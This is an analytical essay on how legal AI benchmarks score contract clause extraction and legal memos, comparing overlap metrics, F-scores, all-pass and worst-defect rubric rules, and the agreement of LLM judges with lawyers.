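Liu and colleagues average the Jaccard overlap over the questions that have a labelled passage. They say this measure reflects how senior lawyers judge a junior's summaries, which should be "accurate but not overly wordy", and that the F-scores simulate how seniors check whether a junior has flagged every relevant clause. To support the claim about summaries, they cite senior lawyers' rates of $2,000 to $3,000 an hour. They did not ask any senior lawyer to confirm either claim.

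Senior lawyers surely want complete and brief work, but that does not validate these formulas. At $3,000 an hour, a senior lawyer who spends two minutes dismissing a false alarm costs the client $100. F2 weights a missed clause four times as heavily as a false alarm, which would put the cost of a missed clause at $400. That may be about right for a notice period in a minor hosting contract, but it is far too low for a consent requirement in the engine licence.

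### A label of 40 words

CUAD accepts an extracted clause if its Jaccard overlap with the clause in the answer key is at least 0.5. Hendrycks and colleagues convert both texts to lower case and remove the punctuation before measuring the overlap. They chose the 0.5 threshold because it seemed qualitatively reasonable.

Suppose the label for the liability cap in one of the game company's distribution agreements contains 40 distinct words. One system returns 36 of them and nothing else. Another returns a passage of 200 distinct words that includes all 40.

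| Rule | 36-word answer | 200-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 36/40 = 0.9 | 40/200 = 0.2 |
| CUAD: overlap of at least 0.5 | Correct | Wrong |
| ContractEval: full coverage | Wrong | Correct |
| Word-level F1 | 0.95 | 0.33 |

Word-level F1, which gave "Blackwell and Munksgaard" 43%, allows partial credit. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses it to score CUAD answers. *StrucChunk* (2026), a paper on searching legal documents, reports character-level precision and recall separately and treats recall as the better main measure.

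Whether a senior lawyer would accept the 36-word answer depends on which four words are missing. If they are "except for confidentiality breaches", the senior would reject the answer, because relying on it might lead them to tell the buyer that the cap limits every claim, when a leak of confidential data could cost the game company far more. If the missing words are "as set forth above", the senior would probably not notice. CUAD's rule accepts the answer in both cases and ContractEval's rejects it in both, so neither rule matches the senior's judgment.

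The 200-word answer is a less serious fault because the extra 160 words take less than a minute to read, but hundreds of such passages would make a report tiresome.

Overlap scores fall only slightly when a few changed words alter a clause's legal effect. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, most of which reverse or greatly alter the sentences' legal force, for example by replacing "must" with "may". The edited sentences still had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.93 with the originals. On seven similarity measures more sophisticated than Jaccard, the edits lowered scores by only 2% to 4% of the range between an unrelated sentence and an identical one. The score from a model that tests whether each sentence logically follows from the other dropped by 67%.

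Baral did not have lawyers rate the edits. A system that copies from a contract is also more likely to leave words out than to change them, but an omitted exception poses the same problem. A benchmark could keep a coverage rule and add a logical test of this kind, so that an answer could omit "as set forth above" and still pass, but would fail if it omitted the exception.

### Returning the whole contract

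A system can satisfy a rule that requires full coverage by returning too much text. CUAD uses a similar rule as an exception for the parties to a contract. Hendrycks and colleagues considered this reasonable because their models could return at most about a paragraph. ContractEval requires full coverage in all 41 categories, and the language models it tests have no such limit.

According to Tekin, 1,244 of the test questions, or 29.7%, have a labelled passage. A system that returned the entire contract in answer to every question would cover all of these passages, so its recall would be 100% and its precision 29.7%. Its F1 would be 0.46, higher than the scores of nine of the 19 systems, and its F2 would be 0.68, level with the best score in ContractEval.

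A system that returned the whole contract would have an average Jaccard overlap close to zero, so anyone who looked at both measures would notice the problem. F2 and Jaccard should therefore be used together, because F2 alone cannot simulate a senior's check if it gives a top score to a junior who hands back the contract unread.

*Thomson* (2026), a paper on training language models, avoids extracts with too much or too little text by using LegalBench's yes/no questions about single CUAD clauses. This makes scoring simple but doesn't help a senior lawyer find the clause in the contract.

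### ContractEval's results

Liu and colleagues report F1 and F2 but not precision and recall, which follow from the two scores. The formulas can be rewritten as 1/P + 1/R = 2/F1 and 1/P + 4/R = 5/F2. Subtracting one from the other gives:

R = 3 / (5/F2 − 2/F1)

GPT 4.1 has an F1 of 0.641 and an F2 of 0.672, which give a recall of 3 / (7.44 − 3.12), or about 0.69, and a precision of about 0.60. The table shows precision and recall calculated this way for the four proprietary models and two of the open ones.

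| | F1 | F2 | Precision | Recall | Jaccard | False "no clause" rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 0.644 | 0.678 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.435 | 0.072 |
| GPT 4.1 | 0.641 | 0.672 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.472 | 0.071 |
| Qwen3 8B (thinking) | 0.540 | 0.512 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.391 | 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.523 | 0.578 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.458 | 0.025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.497 | 0.604 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.506 | 0.011 |
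| Gemma 3 4B | 0.188 | 0.246 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.311 | 0.000 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks sixth of the 19 models on F1 but third on F2, because it has high recall and many false alarms. If the derived figures are applied to Tekin's count of questions, Gemini fully covered about a dozen more labels than GPT 4.1 but raised about 800 more false alarms. GPT 4.1 scores higher on both F1 and F2, but a firm that would rather dismiss 100 false alarms than miss one clause would do better with Gemini.

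Newer models show the same effect. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares Onit's own contract model with five general models on 24 contracts labelled by lawyers. GPT-5.4 had the lowest F1 of the general models, 0.779, with a precision of 0.686 and a recall of 0.902. The paper does not report F2, but those figures give GPT-5.4 an F2 of 0.849, narrowly the highest of the five. Onit's model leads on both measures. The differences are small and the paper gives no margins of error, so the example does not establish which general model is best, but it does show that a buyer could change a vendor's ranking by choosing a different measure, even if they agreed with how every answer was marked.

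### What counts as a miss

The last column of the table gives the false "no clause" rate, which Liu and colleagues define as the share of test cases in which a system reports no clause although the key has one. The denominator is presumably only the questions that have a labelled passage, not all test cases. Only 29.7% of the questions have one, so a rate over all test cases could not exceed 0.297, but the highest rate in the column, for a compressed version of Qwen3 8B, is 0.306.

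On that reading, GPT 4.1 failed on about 31% of the questions with a labelled passage. It reported no clause for only 7% and returned incomplete or wrong text for the other 23% or so. Incomplete or wrong text accounts for about three quarters of GPT 4.1's misses and nearly all of Gemini's. The published scores do not distinguish an answer that is missing four words from one that quotes an unrelated clause.

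The difference between quoting part of a clause and missing it entirely could change which system a senior lawyer prefers. If most of Gemini's failed answers quote part of the right clause, they at least lead the lawyer to the right page. Gemini would then leave the lawyer unaware of only 1% of the clauses that are present, compared with 7% for GPT 4.1. Some failures may be more serious, because test questions with an answer have more than two labelled passages each on average, and a system may have quoted one and overlooked another several pages away.

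The false "no clause" rate can be misleading on its own. Gemma 3 4B never reported that a clause was missing when the key had one, which shows only that it returned some text each time. Liu and colleagues conclude that it retrieved relevant content in every such case, but irrelevant text would have produced the same rate. Gemma covered only about 31% of the labels in full, and its scores imply that it also returned text for more than four fifths of the questions with an empty key. A senior lawyer could not rely on the flags of a junior who always quoted something.

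The Jaccard figures are also hard to interpret as a measure of brevity. The systems had to return whole sentences, but one sample label is only "August 10, 2007". A system that returned a sentence of 15 distinct words containing that date, as instructed, would score 0.2. Most senior lawyers would prefer the sentence, because a date alone does not show what happened that day.

Another, less important oddity is that Liu and colleagues report 4,128 data points, although 41 questions on each of 102 contracts make 4,182. Tekin's study and the *Dataset Card for CUAD* on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, both give 4,182. Most likely, somebody swapped two digits. Even if 54 questions were missing, they would be only 1.3% of the total and could hardly change the main results.

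### Scores for rare clauses

Some of the weakest results in ContractEval are on clauses that matter a great deal in an acquisition. Besides uncapped liability, GPT 4.1 mini and Gemma 3 12B scored close to zero on joint ownership of intellectual property and on the notice needed to stop a contract from renewing. Liu and colleagues attribute these low scores to the difficulty and rarity of such clauses.

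The scoring rule may partly explain the newer models' poor results on uncapped liability. In Tekin's study, an older model found 81% of the labelled passages in this category under CUAD's rule, which is more lenient than ContractEval's, but its precision was only 8%. If a label contains both a cap and its exceptions, a system that quotes only the exceptions answers the question fairly well but fails under ContractEval. Without the models' answers, nobody can tell whether the newer models missed these clauses or quoted too little of them.

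The test set is also too small to settle the matter. It has 13 contracts with a labelled passage on uncapped liability and only seven on joint ownership, so one contract changes recall on joint ownership by 14 percentage points. Tekin found that only nine of the 41 categories have at least 30 contracts with a labelled passage and at least 30 without. Eighteen categories meet a minimum of 20, and two meet a minimum of 40.

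Even 30 contracts leave a lot of uncertainty. Tekin calculates that a system that succeeds on 27 of 30 independent cases has an observed success rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 97%. A senior lawyer might trust a system at the upper end of that range but recheck every contract at the lower end.

### A stricter test of content

Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, show how much a score can depend on the scoring rule. They ran four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, three times on all 510 CUAD contracts. They first scored only whether a model reported a clause as present. GPT-5.2 missed 11.6% of the clauses in the key and wrongly reported 11.8% of the absent clauses as present. Gemini 3 Flash missed 4.5% but wrongly reported 19.1% of the absent ones.

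Another language model then compared the extracted text with the label. It rejected any answer that changed an amount, a date or a duty, or omitted an exception. By this standard, GPT-5.2 gave the right content for 42.6% of the clauses in the key, although it had detected 88.4% of them.

The strict rule catches the missing exception in the 36-word answer, as a senior lawyer would want. But it also rejects an answer that includes an exception or condition absent from the label, so it could fail the 200-word answer for quoting accurate text from the next sentence. Yadav and Gurugubelli did not check the verdicts against lawyers' judgments. The 42.6% may therefore underestimate how many answers a senior lawyer would accept, and the 88.4% almost certainly overestimates it.

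### How much the reviewer has to read

A senior lawyer deciding whether to use a system also wants to know how much reading it will create. Tekin's study is useful here because it distinguishes between several units. Tekin used a public version of RoBERTa, an older language model, trained on CUAD. For each category, he looked for a setting that would find 90% of the labelled passages in 62 contracts from the training set. For 12 categories no setting achieved this, so he used the one that returned the most text.

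On the 102 test contracts, the model returned 30,464 passages, or about 300 per contract. Many were overlapping versions of the same text.

| Result | Denominator | Meaning for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: 82.2% | 2,643 labelled passages | The model left 471 passages unfound |
| Precision by CUAD's formula: 8.2% | 2,172 labelled passages found, plus 24,272 returned passages that match no label | No direct meaning, because the formula mixes two units |
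| Matching share: 20.3% | 30,464 returned passages | About one in five passages in the pile is relevant |
| False-alarm rate: 45.4% | 2,938 questions with an empty key | The reviewer has to rule out a clause on nearly half of the questions that have none |

Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a precision of about 30% means reading roughly two irrelevant clauses for each relevant one. By the same reasoning, a precision of 8.2% would mean reading about 11, but the returned passages include only about four irrelevant ones for each relevant one. The figures differ because CUAD's formula counts a labelled passage once, even if several returned passages match it, but counts every unmatched passage as a separate false alarm. Tekin did not measure reading time, and a lawyer could probably dismiss overlapping versions of a passage quickly.

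The false-alarm rate is the easiest figure to compare with ContractEval, because ContractEval also counts at most one false alarm per question. Liu and colleagues' scores imply a rate of about 20% for GPT 4.1 and 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini therefore raised false alarms about as often as Tekin's much older model. Gemini's answers would still take far less time to check if it returned one passage per question instead of a dozen.

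Small details of the scoring software can also change the score. Tekin's first version of the scorer treated spaces differently from CUAD's official code and lacked the special rule for the parties to a contract. When he corrected the matching and scored the same outputs again, recall rose from 77.7% to 82.0%.

Error rates also vary widely between clauses, which the averages don't show. The older model returned text for 6 of the 30 contracts that had no assignment clause, but for 75 of the 76 that had no change-of-control clause. Of the game company's 100 contracts, 20 contain a change-of-control clause. At the same error rate, the model would produce false alarms on about 79 of the other 80. The senior lawyer would need someone to reread nearly every contract, which the first pass should have made unnecessary.

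## Rubrics and how their marks are combined

A benchmark can mark an extracted clause by comparing it with a labelled passage, but that does not work for a memo that explains what the clause means for a deal. For written advice, benchmark makers usually ask lawyers to write a rubric for each task. The makers also need a rule for combining dozens of marks into one score, and the choice of rule can determine whether a memo is rated almost perfect or a failure.

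### A partner's review in 57 criteria

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), launched in May 2026, tests whole assignments instead of single clauses. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task that resembles the game company's sale, in which a buyer plans to acquire a fictional software company for $458 million. The system receives a short instruction from a partner and a data room with eight important contracts and other papers that may or may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. It has to find the change-of-control provisions, judge how much they endanger the deal, recommend next steps, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board.

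The makers planted nine legal issues in these documents. For each issue, the rubric has four to nine criteria on the underlying facts, the severity rating, the money at stake and the recommended action. Some are simple, such as whether the memo reports that an exclusive licence becomes non-exclusive after a change of control. Others require the memo to calculate the total exposure, set out a timetable for consents, or reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently. The rubric has 57 criteria in all, and a language model marks each one separately as pass or fail.

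A clause-level benchmark could use this method without the data room. The table gives criteria a lawyer might write for the game company's engine licence if the system received the licence and a short description of the deal.

| What the senior lawyer checks | Possible criterion |
|---|---|
| Whether the junior found the restriction | The answer quotes the assignment clause, including "by operation of law" |
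| Whether it affects this deal | The answer explains that the clause generally does not apply to a share purchase, but that an asset purchase would typically need consent |
| How much it matters | The answer rates the licence as critical, because the company cannot sell its games without the engine |
| What the buyer should do | The answer recommends asking the licensor for consent before closing |
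| What remains unknown | The answer reports that the schedule of transfer restrictions is missing |
| Whether the advice goes too far | The answer does not recommend renegotiating terms that the purchase leaves unaffected |

A clause label could express only the first of these criteria. The last follows the rubrics for Harvey's contracting tasks, which Grupen and colleagues say also cover edits a system should not make. Without such criteria, a system can earn marks by mentioning everything, much as it can satisfy a coverage rule by returning the whole contract.

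Thomson Reuters (2026), a competitor of Harvey with its own benchmark, objects that scores based only on pass/fail criteria can hide failures where an answer names the right legal doctrine but misapplies it. How far this objection applies depends on the wording of each criterion. It is fair for a criterion such as "identifies the assignment clause", but has less force against the second criterion in the table, which an answer that misapplies the clause would fail.

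Overlap between criteria is another problem. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark for open-ended legal tasks, legal experts followed the principle that criteria in one rubric should not test the same legal point repeatedly. LAB's criteria for an issue test different points, but they depend on each other. A memo that overlooks a contract will also fail to rate the issue's severity or recommend what to do about it, so one oversight can lose nine marks on one issue and four on another.

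Good rubrics also take a long time to write. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Vals AI benchmark of 413 questions on US law, with an average of 9.4 criteria per question. Writing and reviewing each question, with its model answer and rubric, took about four hours of lawyers' time. At that rate, rubrics for all 4,182 contract-question pairs in ContractEval would take nearly 17,000 hours. A clause-level benchmark could save most of this time by keeping labels for simple questions, such as governing law, and using rubrics only for clauses that require judgment.

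### Harvey's argument for all-pass grading

LAB counts a task as complete only if the work meets every criterion, a rule known as all-pass grading. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is "materially incomplete" rather than 80% useful. A missed risk could change the economics of the deal, force the lawyers to redo the analysis before closing, or emerge as a problem afterwards.

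This argument is convincing for missed risks. If the junior overlooks the engine licence and the licensor later ends it, 99 correct entries on other contracts will be little help to the buyer. But the rule applies to every criterion, and some of LAB's criteria are about formatting choices rather than risks. A memo that fails only on formatting gets the same score as one that omits the engine licence.

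File names are an extreme case, since a senior lawyer would simply rename a misnamed file. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of LAB. According to its *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), a system had to save its work under the exact file name in the instructions, whereas Harvey's version accepted near matches.

Senior lawyers expect to correct small faults in a junior's work. The attorneys who marked up the liability cap in ACORD changed both a section number and opening words that put the exceptions at risk, but only the second fault would have been a reason to reject the draft. All-pass grading therefore tests whether a supervisor could send a draft out unchanged, which is a stricter standard than whether the draft is useful to the supervisor. The stricter standard is closer to the reason Grupen and colleagues gave for the rule in June, that it is the best way to separate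 effective systems from those not ready for autonomous legal work.

Even as a test of autonomous work, the rule depends on the quality of the criteria. Mercor, which also runs the benchmark, explains on its *Harvey LAB* page that the rubrics reflect what a supervising partner or client would check before the work goes out. But a partner checks many things that would not be grounds for rejection. Legal Research Bench applied a stricter test, in which its lawyers included a criterion only if they judged it necessary for a correct answer. They also weighted each criterion from one to three, with the central legal conclusion always at three.

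The choice of rule still makes a large difference there. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available weight but got only 42.9% of questions entirely right. Across all 13 models, the average all-pass rate was about 27%. The models missed a highest-weight criterion on only 29.5% of questions, or about 41% of the failures, so a rule that required only those criteria would have passed about 70% of the answers.

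A senior lawyer would probably accept fewer than 70% of the answers. Drozdov and colleagues report that lower-weighted criteria often required a particular statute or controlling case, and another 4.3% of answers met every criterion but cited an invalid source. The true figure may lie between 27% and 70%, which is too wide a range for a law firm to learn much about how many answers it could use.

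### What 94.1% of criteria and 11.7% of tasks imply

The gap is even wider on LAB, where the rubrics are longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports Harvey's evaluation of the model on private held-out tasks. The model met 94.1% of the criteria on average but completed only 11.7% of the tasks. Harvey (2026) announced the same task score the day the model was released in July.

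Suppose that a rubric has 57 criteria and that the model has a 94.1% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all of them is:

0.941^57 ≈ 0.03

The actual rate was almost four times as high, which suggests that failures cluster, with several in some memos and none in others. Differences in rubric length could explain part of this, because short rubrics are easier to pass. They cannot explain the results of Anthropic's own run on 1,235 public tasks, in which Opus 5 met 93.74% of the criteria and completed 23.58% of the tasks. The shortest rubric in that run had 23 criteria and the median had 56. Even if every rubric had been as short as the shortest, independent failures would have produced a lower rate than the actual one:

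0.9374^23 ≈ 0.226

The two runs also show that the average share of criteria met is a poor predictor of the share of tasks completed. Opus 5's completion rate was twice as high on the public tasks as on the held-out ones, even though it met a slightly smaller share of the criteria on the public tasks. The cause is unclear because the tasks were different and Anthropic used its own software with fewer tools.

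The held-out figures give a rough idea of what a failing memo looks like. With 57 criteria, a memo would miss 3.4 on average, or 3.8 excluding the 11.7% of memos that miss none. In the change-of-control rubric, an issue has about six criteria on average, so a memo that overlooks an entire issue should lose about six marks. Every other failing memo loses at least one, so for the average to be 3.8, no more than about half of the failing memos can have overlooked an entire issue.

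This calculation assumes that the held-out rubrics resemble the published one. If they do, then in at least half of the failing memos the model found something on every issue but omitted part of the analysis or got part of it wrong. A senior lawyer might correct such a memo quickly if it lacked a date, but not if it recommended closing without the licensor's consent. Neither published percentage distinguishes between these two kinds of error.

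### Why LAB has several leaderboards

In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), the best model in May was Claude Opus 4.7, which completed 7.1% of the held-out tasks. Scores have since risen considerably, but they depend on who runs the test.

| | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis | Mercor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 120 private | 120 private | 1,749 public |
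| Best system | Gemini 4 Argon | Astra for Law 6.2 | – |
| Tasks completed | 27.1% | 20.8% | 27.4% |
| Criteria met by that system | 96.3% | 94.4% | – |
| Models used as judges | GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 | A language model |
| Extra condition | None | No material hallucination | None |

The Vals AI results date from 19 November. Vals AI uses Harvey's software and tools with some repairs, and averages the two judges' task scores. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* averages over three judges and gives no credit for a task if the work contains an invented or false statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. At the July launch, Artificial Analysis also replaced Harvey's tools for producing documents with a simple tool for running code.

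The rubrics list what a memo should contain, so they do not penalise a memo for adding a clause that does not exist. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than the leading system, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored only 8.9% under the extra condition. Artificial Analysis added this condition after Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations strongly affected which outputs lawyers preferred.

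Systems can also rank differently depending on the version. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Meta's Muse Wonder Full leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 23.3% to 16.3%, but on Artificial Analysis, Astra leads by 15.0% to 13.1%. The hallucination check probably explains much of the reversal, because Muse Wonder Full averaged 0.62 material hallucinations per task and Astra 0.06, though the different tools and judges may also have contributed. A senior lawyer would surely want the check, since an invented clause can waste more time than a missing heading.

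All-pass grading also magnifies mistakes by the benchmark's makers. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could meet. If each belonged to a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks, or 14%, had been impossible to pass. The same 17 criteria would have lowered an average over several thousand criteria by a fraction of a percentage point. A judge's error can have a similar effect, because one mistaken "fail" fails the whole task.

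Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist, points out at LawNext that LAB comes from a major vendor, Harvey, whose team decided what good legal work looks like in consultation with research partners. He does not think this makes the benchmark unreliable. Harvey has published the rubrics for the public tasks, so law firms can at least check whether they agree with the criteria.

### Letting the worst defect set the score

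Another rule grades work by its most serious fault. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, applied it to contract clauses drafted by four small, inexpensive models. The prompts covered 22 types of clause, 34 ways a clause can fail, and contracts with businesses, consumers and governments. The study reports 8,956 scored clauses, although its table of overall results adds up to 8,869.

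Its rubric, LENS-CRAFT, has nine dimensions:

- legal soundness
- clarity of expression
- completeness
- fit with the scenario
- regulatory compliance
- allocation of risk
- consistency with the rest of the contract
- formal drafting quality
- robustness when the prompt changes

Each dimension gets a mark from 1 (ready for use) to 5 (a defect so severe that the clause may be void or illegal). The highest mark becomes the clause's final score.

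Suppose a model drafts a liability cap for one of the game company's distribution agreements. The clause is clear and well organised, but it omits the exception for breach of confidentiality. It gets a 1 on eight dimensions and a 4 on completeness:

mean = (8 × 1 + 4) / 9 ≈ 1.33

maximum = 4

The clause looks almost ready to sign if its marks are averaged, but taking the maximum puts it in the category Narayanan and Singh call highly problematic, which is closer to how a lawyer for the store would see it.

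Under this rule, 23.9% of the clauses were ready for use, and 22.9% scored 4. Only seven clauses scored 5. GPT-5.4 Nano did best, with 42.6% ready for use, compared with 9.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Clauses for consumer contracts most often scored 4, partly because models wrote broad disclaimers that may conflict with consumer protection law.

Narayanan and Singh argue that this distribution supports their rule, but the rule helped to produce it, because taking the highest of nine marks always gives a score at least as bad as the average. To validate the rule, they would need to show that lawyers reject the clauses that score 4 and accept those that score 1.

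The rule is also sensitive to grading errors. If the grader wrongly gave a 4 on each dimension 3% of the time, independently of the others, about 24% of flawless clauses would end up with a 4. Three language models did the grading in this study. Each scored the clause, then ranked the others' assessments without knowing which model wrote them, and the highest-ranked assessment became the result. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also being tested, though it did poorly and there is no sign that it benefited.

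Human reviewers checked roughly 10% of the outputs. They deliberately included severe and exceptional cases, so the sample was not random. Narayanan and Singh leave studies of agreement between raters to future work, and they acknowledge that lawyers may reasonably disagree about whether a clause is enforceable or commercially sensible.

Robustness fits a senior lawyer's review badly. It depends on whether the model drafts similar clauses when the prompt changes, which nobody can see from a single clause. Gemini's lowest average mark, 2.60, was for robustness. A law firm would want to know how robust the system is before buying it, but a senior lawyer deciding whether to accept a clause would not lower its grade because a different prompt might have produced a worse one.

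### Which rule suits which decision

Suppose a rubric for a memo on the game company's contracts has 20 criteria. Five concern serious points and carry three marks each, and the other 15 carry one mark each, for a total of 30. One memo omits the consent requirement in the engine licence but is otherwise perfect. Another covers every serious point but has three small faults, such as a wrong date in the summary of a minor hosting contract.

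| Rule | Memo that omits the consent requirement | Memo with three small faults |
|---|---|---|
| Average of criteria | 95% | 85% |
| Weighted average | 90% | 90% |
| Worst defect, from 1 to 5 | 4 | 2 |
| All-pass | Fail | Fail |

A senior lawyer could correct the second memo in a few minutes. The first is more dangerous because it looks finished, and nothing in it would prompt the senior lawyer to go back to the engine licence. The plain average gives the first memo the higher mark, and only the worst-defect rule ranks the two as a senior lawyer would.

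Heavier weights would help in this example. If the serious points carried ten marks each, the first memo would score 85% and the second 95%. But with any fixed weights, a long enough list of minor successes can make up for a serious omission. RedlineBench's weighted rubrics have the same limitation.

The worst defect is therefore the better guide for deciding whether to accept a draft or return it, but it is a poor measure of how much work the draft needs. A clause with a 3 on all nine dimensions gets a better final score than one with eight 1s and a single 4, even though adding one missing exception may take much less time than rewriting the whole clause. Inserting "except for breach of confidentiality", for example, takes seconds once somebody has noticed that it is missing. To estimate correction time, a benchmark could weight each criterion by the minutes a defect takes to fix rather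 than by its importance.

All-pass grading suits a decision to send work out without review, provided that every criterion is necessary, but it is poorly suited to comparing weak systems. When Artificial Analysis launched its version in July, 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks, so the main score did not distinguish between them. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a near-pass rate, which allows one or two missed criteria. Work with small faults can therefore count as a near-pass, but so can work that misses only the consent requirement.

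A law firm choosing between systems can learn more from averages, because every criterion contributes to them, but an average also depends on how the criteria are weighted. *RRSI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve their own software, pools the criteria from all of its LAB tasks, so a task with 194 criteria counts more than eight times as much as one with 23, even though it is not necessarily more important.

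Senior lawyers could supply the missing information by sorting the criteria before the test. For each criterion, several of them would say whether a failure would make them return the work or correct it themselves. The consent requirement would belong in the first group and the wrong date in the second. The benchmark could then report how often a system's work would be good enough not to return, and how many corrections that work would need. A firm that disagreed about a criterion could move it to the other group and recalculate the results from the existing marks.

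## Lawyers and language models as graders

Some criteria cover faults that would make a senior lawyer return the work, and others cover faults the lawyer would correct themselves. Separating the two helps only if the grader applies each criterion as a senior lawyer would. Most rubric benchmarks use a language model as the grader, usually called an LLM judge, because lawyers are slow and expensive. Most of the evidence on how well LLM judges match lawyers comes from court cases, exams and legal consultations, and very little comes from contracts.

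### How an LLM judge marks an answer

*LexRubric* publishes the full instructions for its judge, a fairly small open model called Qwen3.6-27B. The benchmark has 649 Chinese legal questions, with 19 criteria each on average, and each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Negative criteria describe faults. In one example, an answer loses six points if it advises a defendant to admit to a disputed loan in exchange for easier terms. The marking works as follows:

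1. The judge receives the question, the answer and a single criterion. It does not see the other criteria.
2. It writes a short explanation and then returns "true" or "false".
3. If the criterion contains several requirements, the answer must meet all of them. Wording that is too general, or that supports the criterion only after several steps of inference, counts as a failure.
4. For a negative criterion, "true" means that the answer has the fault. The instructions explain this at length, presumably because models tend to get it the wrong way round.
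5. Ordinary software adds up the points and divides them by the highest possible total.

Grades can depend heavily on wording. In one published example, a criterion worth seven points required the answer to point out that two men in a counterfeit cigarette case might be suspected of certain other crimes. The answer said that their conduct was more consistent with those crimes. Many lawyers would have awarded the points, but the judge withheld them because the answer did not directly say that the men might be suspected of those crimes.

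Judges also differ in what they can consult. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of German legal exam cases. Its creators give the judge a model solution and ask it to mark ten aspects of the answer, from 20 points for the correct result to two for formalities. Enguehard and colleagues' judge has no reference answer, although they cite research that found judges perform significantly worse without good ones. For the game company's engine licence, a judge without a reference answer would itself have to work out whether the assignment clause covers the planned merger, the same question the tested system had to answer.

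A benchmark with several judges can have them vote on each criterion, so that two passes out of three count as a pass, or it can average their scores, as Vals AI and Artificial Analysis do for Harvey's tasks. A split vote also shows which criteria a lawyer should look at. As with panels of lawyers, neither method corrects a mistake that all the judges share.

### Comparing the judge with chance and with lawyers

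Raw agreement between a judge and a lawyer can be high simply because most criteria are met. Claude Opus 5 met 94.1% of the criteria on Harvey's private tasks. If lawyers would have given the same marks, a judge that passed every criterion without reading the memo would agree with them 94.1% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.

The kappa between a language model and a lawyer should be compared with the kappa between two lawyers. A kappa of 0.6 between model and lawyer is good if two lawyers also reach 0.6 with each other, but poor if they reach 0.9.

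Nagl and colleagues use a more direct test. They set aside one human reviewer at a time and check whether that reviewer or the language model judge agrees more closely with the remaining reviewers. Because the model is cheaper, it can do slightly worse than the reviewer and still count as a match. It passes if it matches or beats at least half of the reviewers.

### Validation on cases, exams and consultations

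For *LexRubric*, three legal experts independently marked six models' answers to 50 questions, using the same criteria as the judge. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) turned Korean court judgments into lists of issues. Two groups of licensed lawyers then marked whether each model answer to 44 of these cases raised each issue and reached the court's conclusion on it.

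Nagl and colleagues collected 45 solutions to 15 exam cases. For each case, one solution came from a person working alone, one from a person using AI and one from a model. Three reviewers marked each solution without knowing which kind it was. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tested a task closer to clause extraction. Their language-model judges read 30 sets of passages from ten European Court of Human Rights cases and decided whether each set was enough to conclude that a state had violated someone's rights. One legal expert assessed the same sets.

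| | Human graders with each other | Judge with human graders |
|---|---|---|
| *LexRubric* | Not reported | 79.36% of criteria, kappa 0.589 |
| Lee and colleagues | Alpha 0.87 | Alpha 0.62–0.74 for GPT and Gemini judges |
| Nagl and colleagues, work by people | Reliability 0.71 (alone) and 0.46 (with AI) | Kappa 0.60 on pass or fail |
| Nagl and colleagues, work by models | Reliability 0.69 | Kappa 0.40 on pass or fail |
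| Namazov and colleagues | Only one expert | Kappa 0.40 for the best judge |

The figures are not directly comparable. Alpha here is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Reliability is roughly the share of the variation in one reviewer's marks that comes from real differences between the solutions.

The two agreement figures in *LexRubric* imply that the judge and an expert would have agreed on about half of the criteria by chance. On an average answer, they differed on about four of the 19 criteria. Without a figure for agreement between the experts, it is unclear whether a fourth expert would have agreed with them more often than the judge did.

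In the Korean study, the lawyers clearly agreed more with each other than with the models. When Lee and colleagues compared one of the Gemini judges with the lawyers, the judge often accepted issues that the lawyers rejected but rarely rejected issues they accepted. It tended to treat similar legal concepts as identical. In a contract benchmark, such a judge might pass a memo stating that the engine licence requires notice to the licensor, when the correct answer under the criterion is consent. The alphas may overstate agreement on individual issues, because half of the ten-point score depends only on whether the model predicted the court's final order.

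The same study gives a good reason to mark criteria separately. When Lee and colleagues asked the judges for one overall mark from 0 to 10, with the entire court judgment for reference, every pair of judges agreed less than they did on scores built up from separate issues.

In the German study, the highest and lowest of the three reviews of a solution differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points on solutions written by people. On those solutions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched or beat three of the five reviewers. On solutions written by models, GPT-5.4-mini matched none of the five, and all six judges that Nagl and colleagues tried did worse than on solutions written by people. This is worrying because benchmarks mostly use judges to mark work by models. However, each reviewer marked only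 7 to 21 solutions of each kind, while the test's designers recommend 50 to 100.

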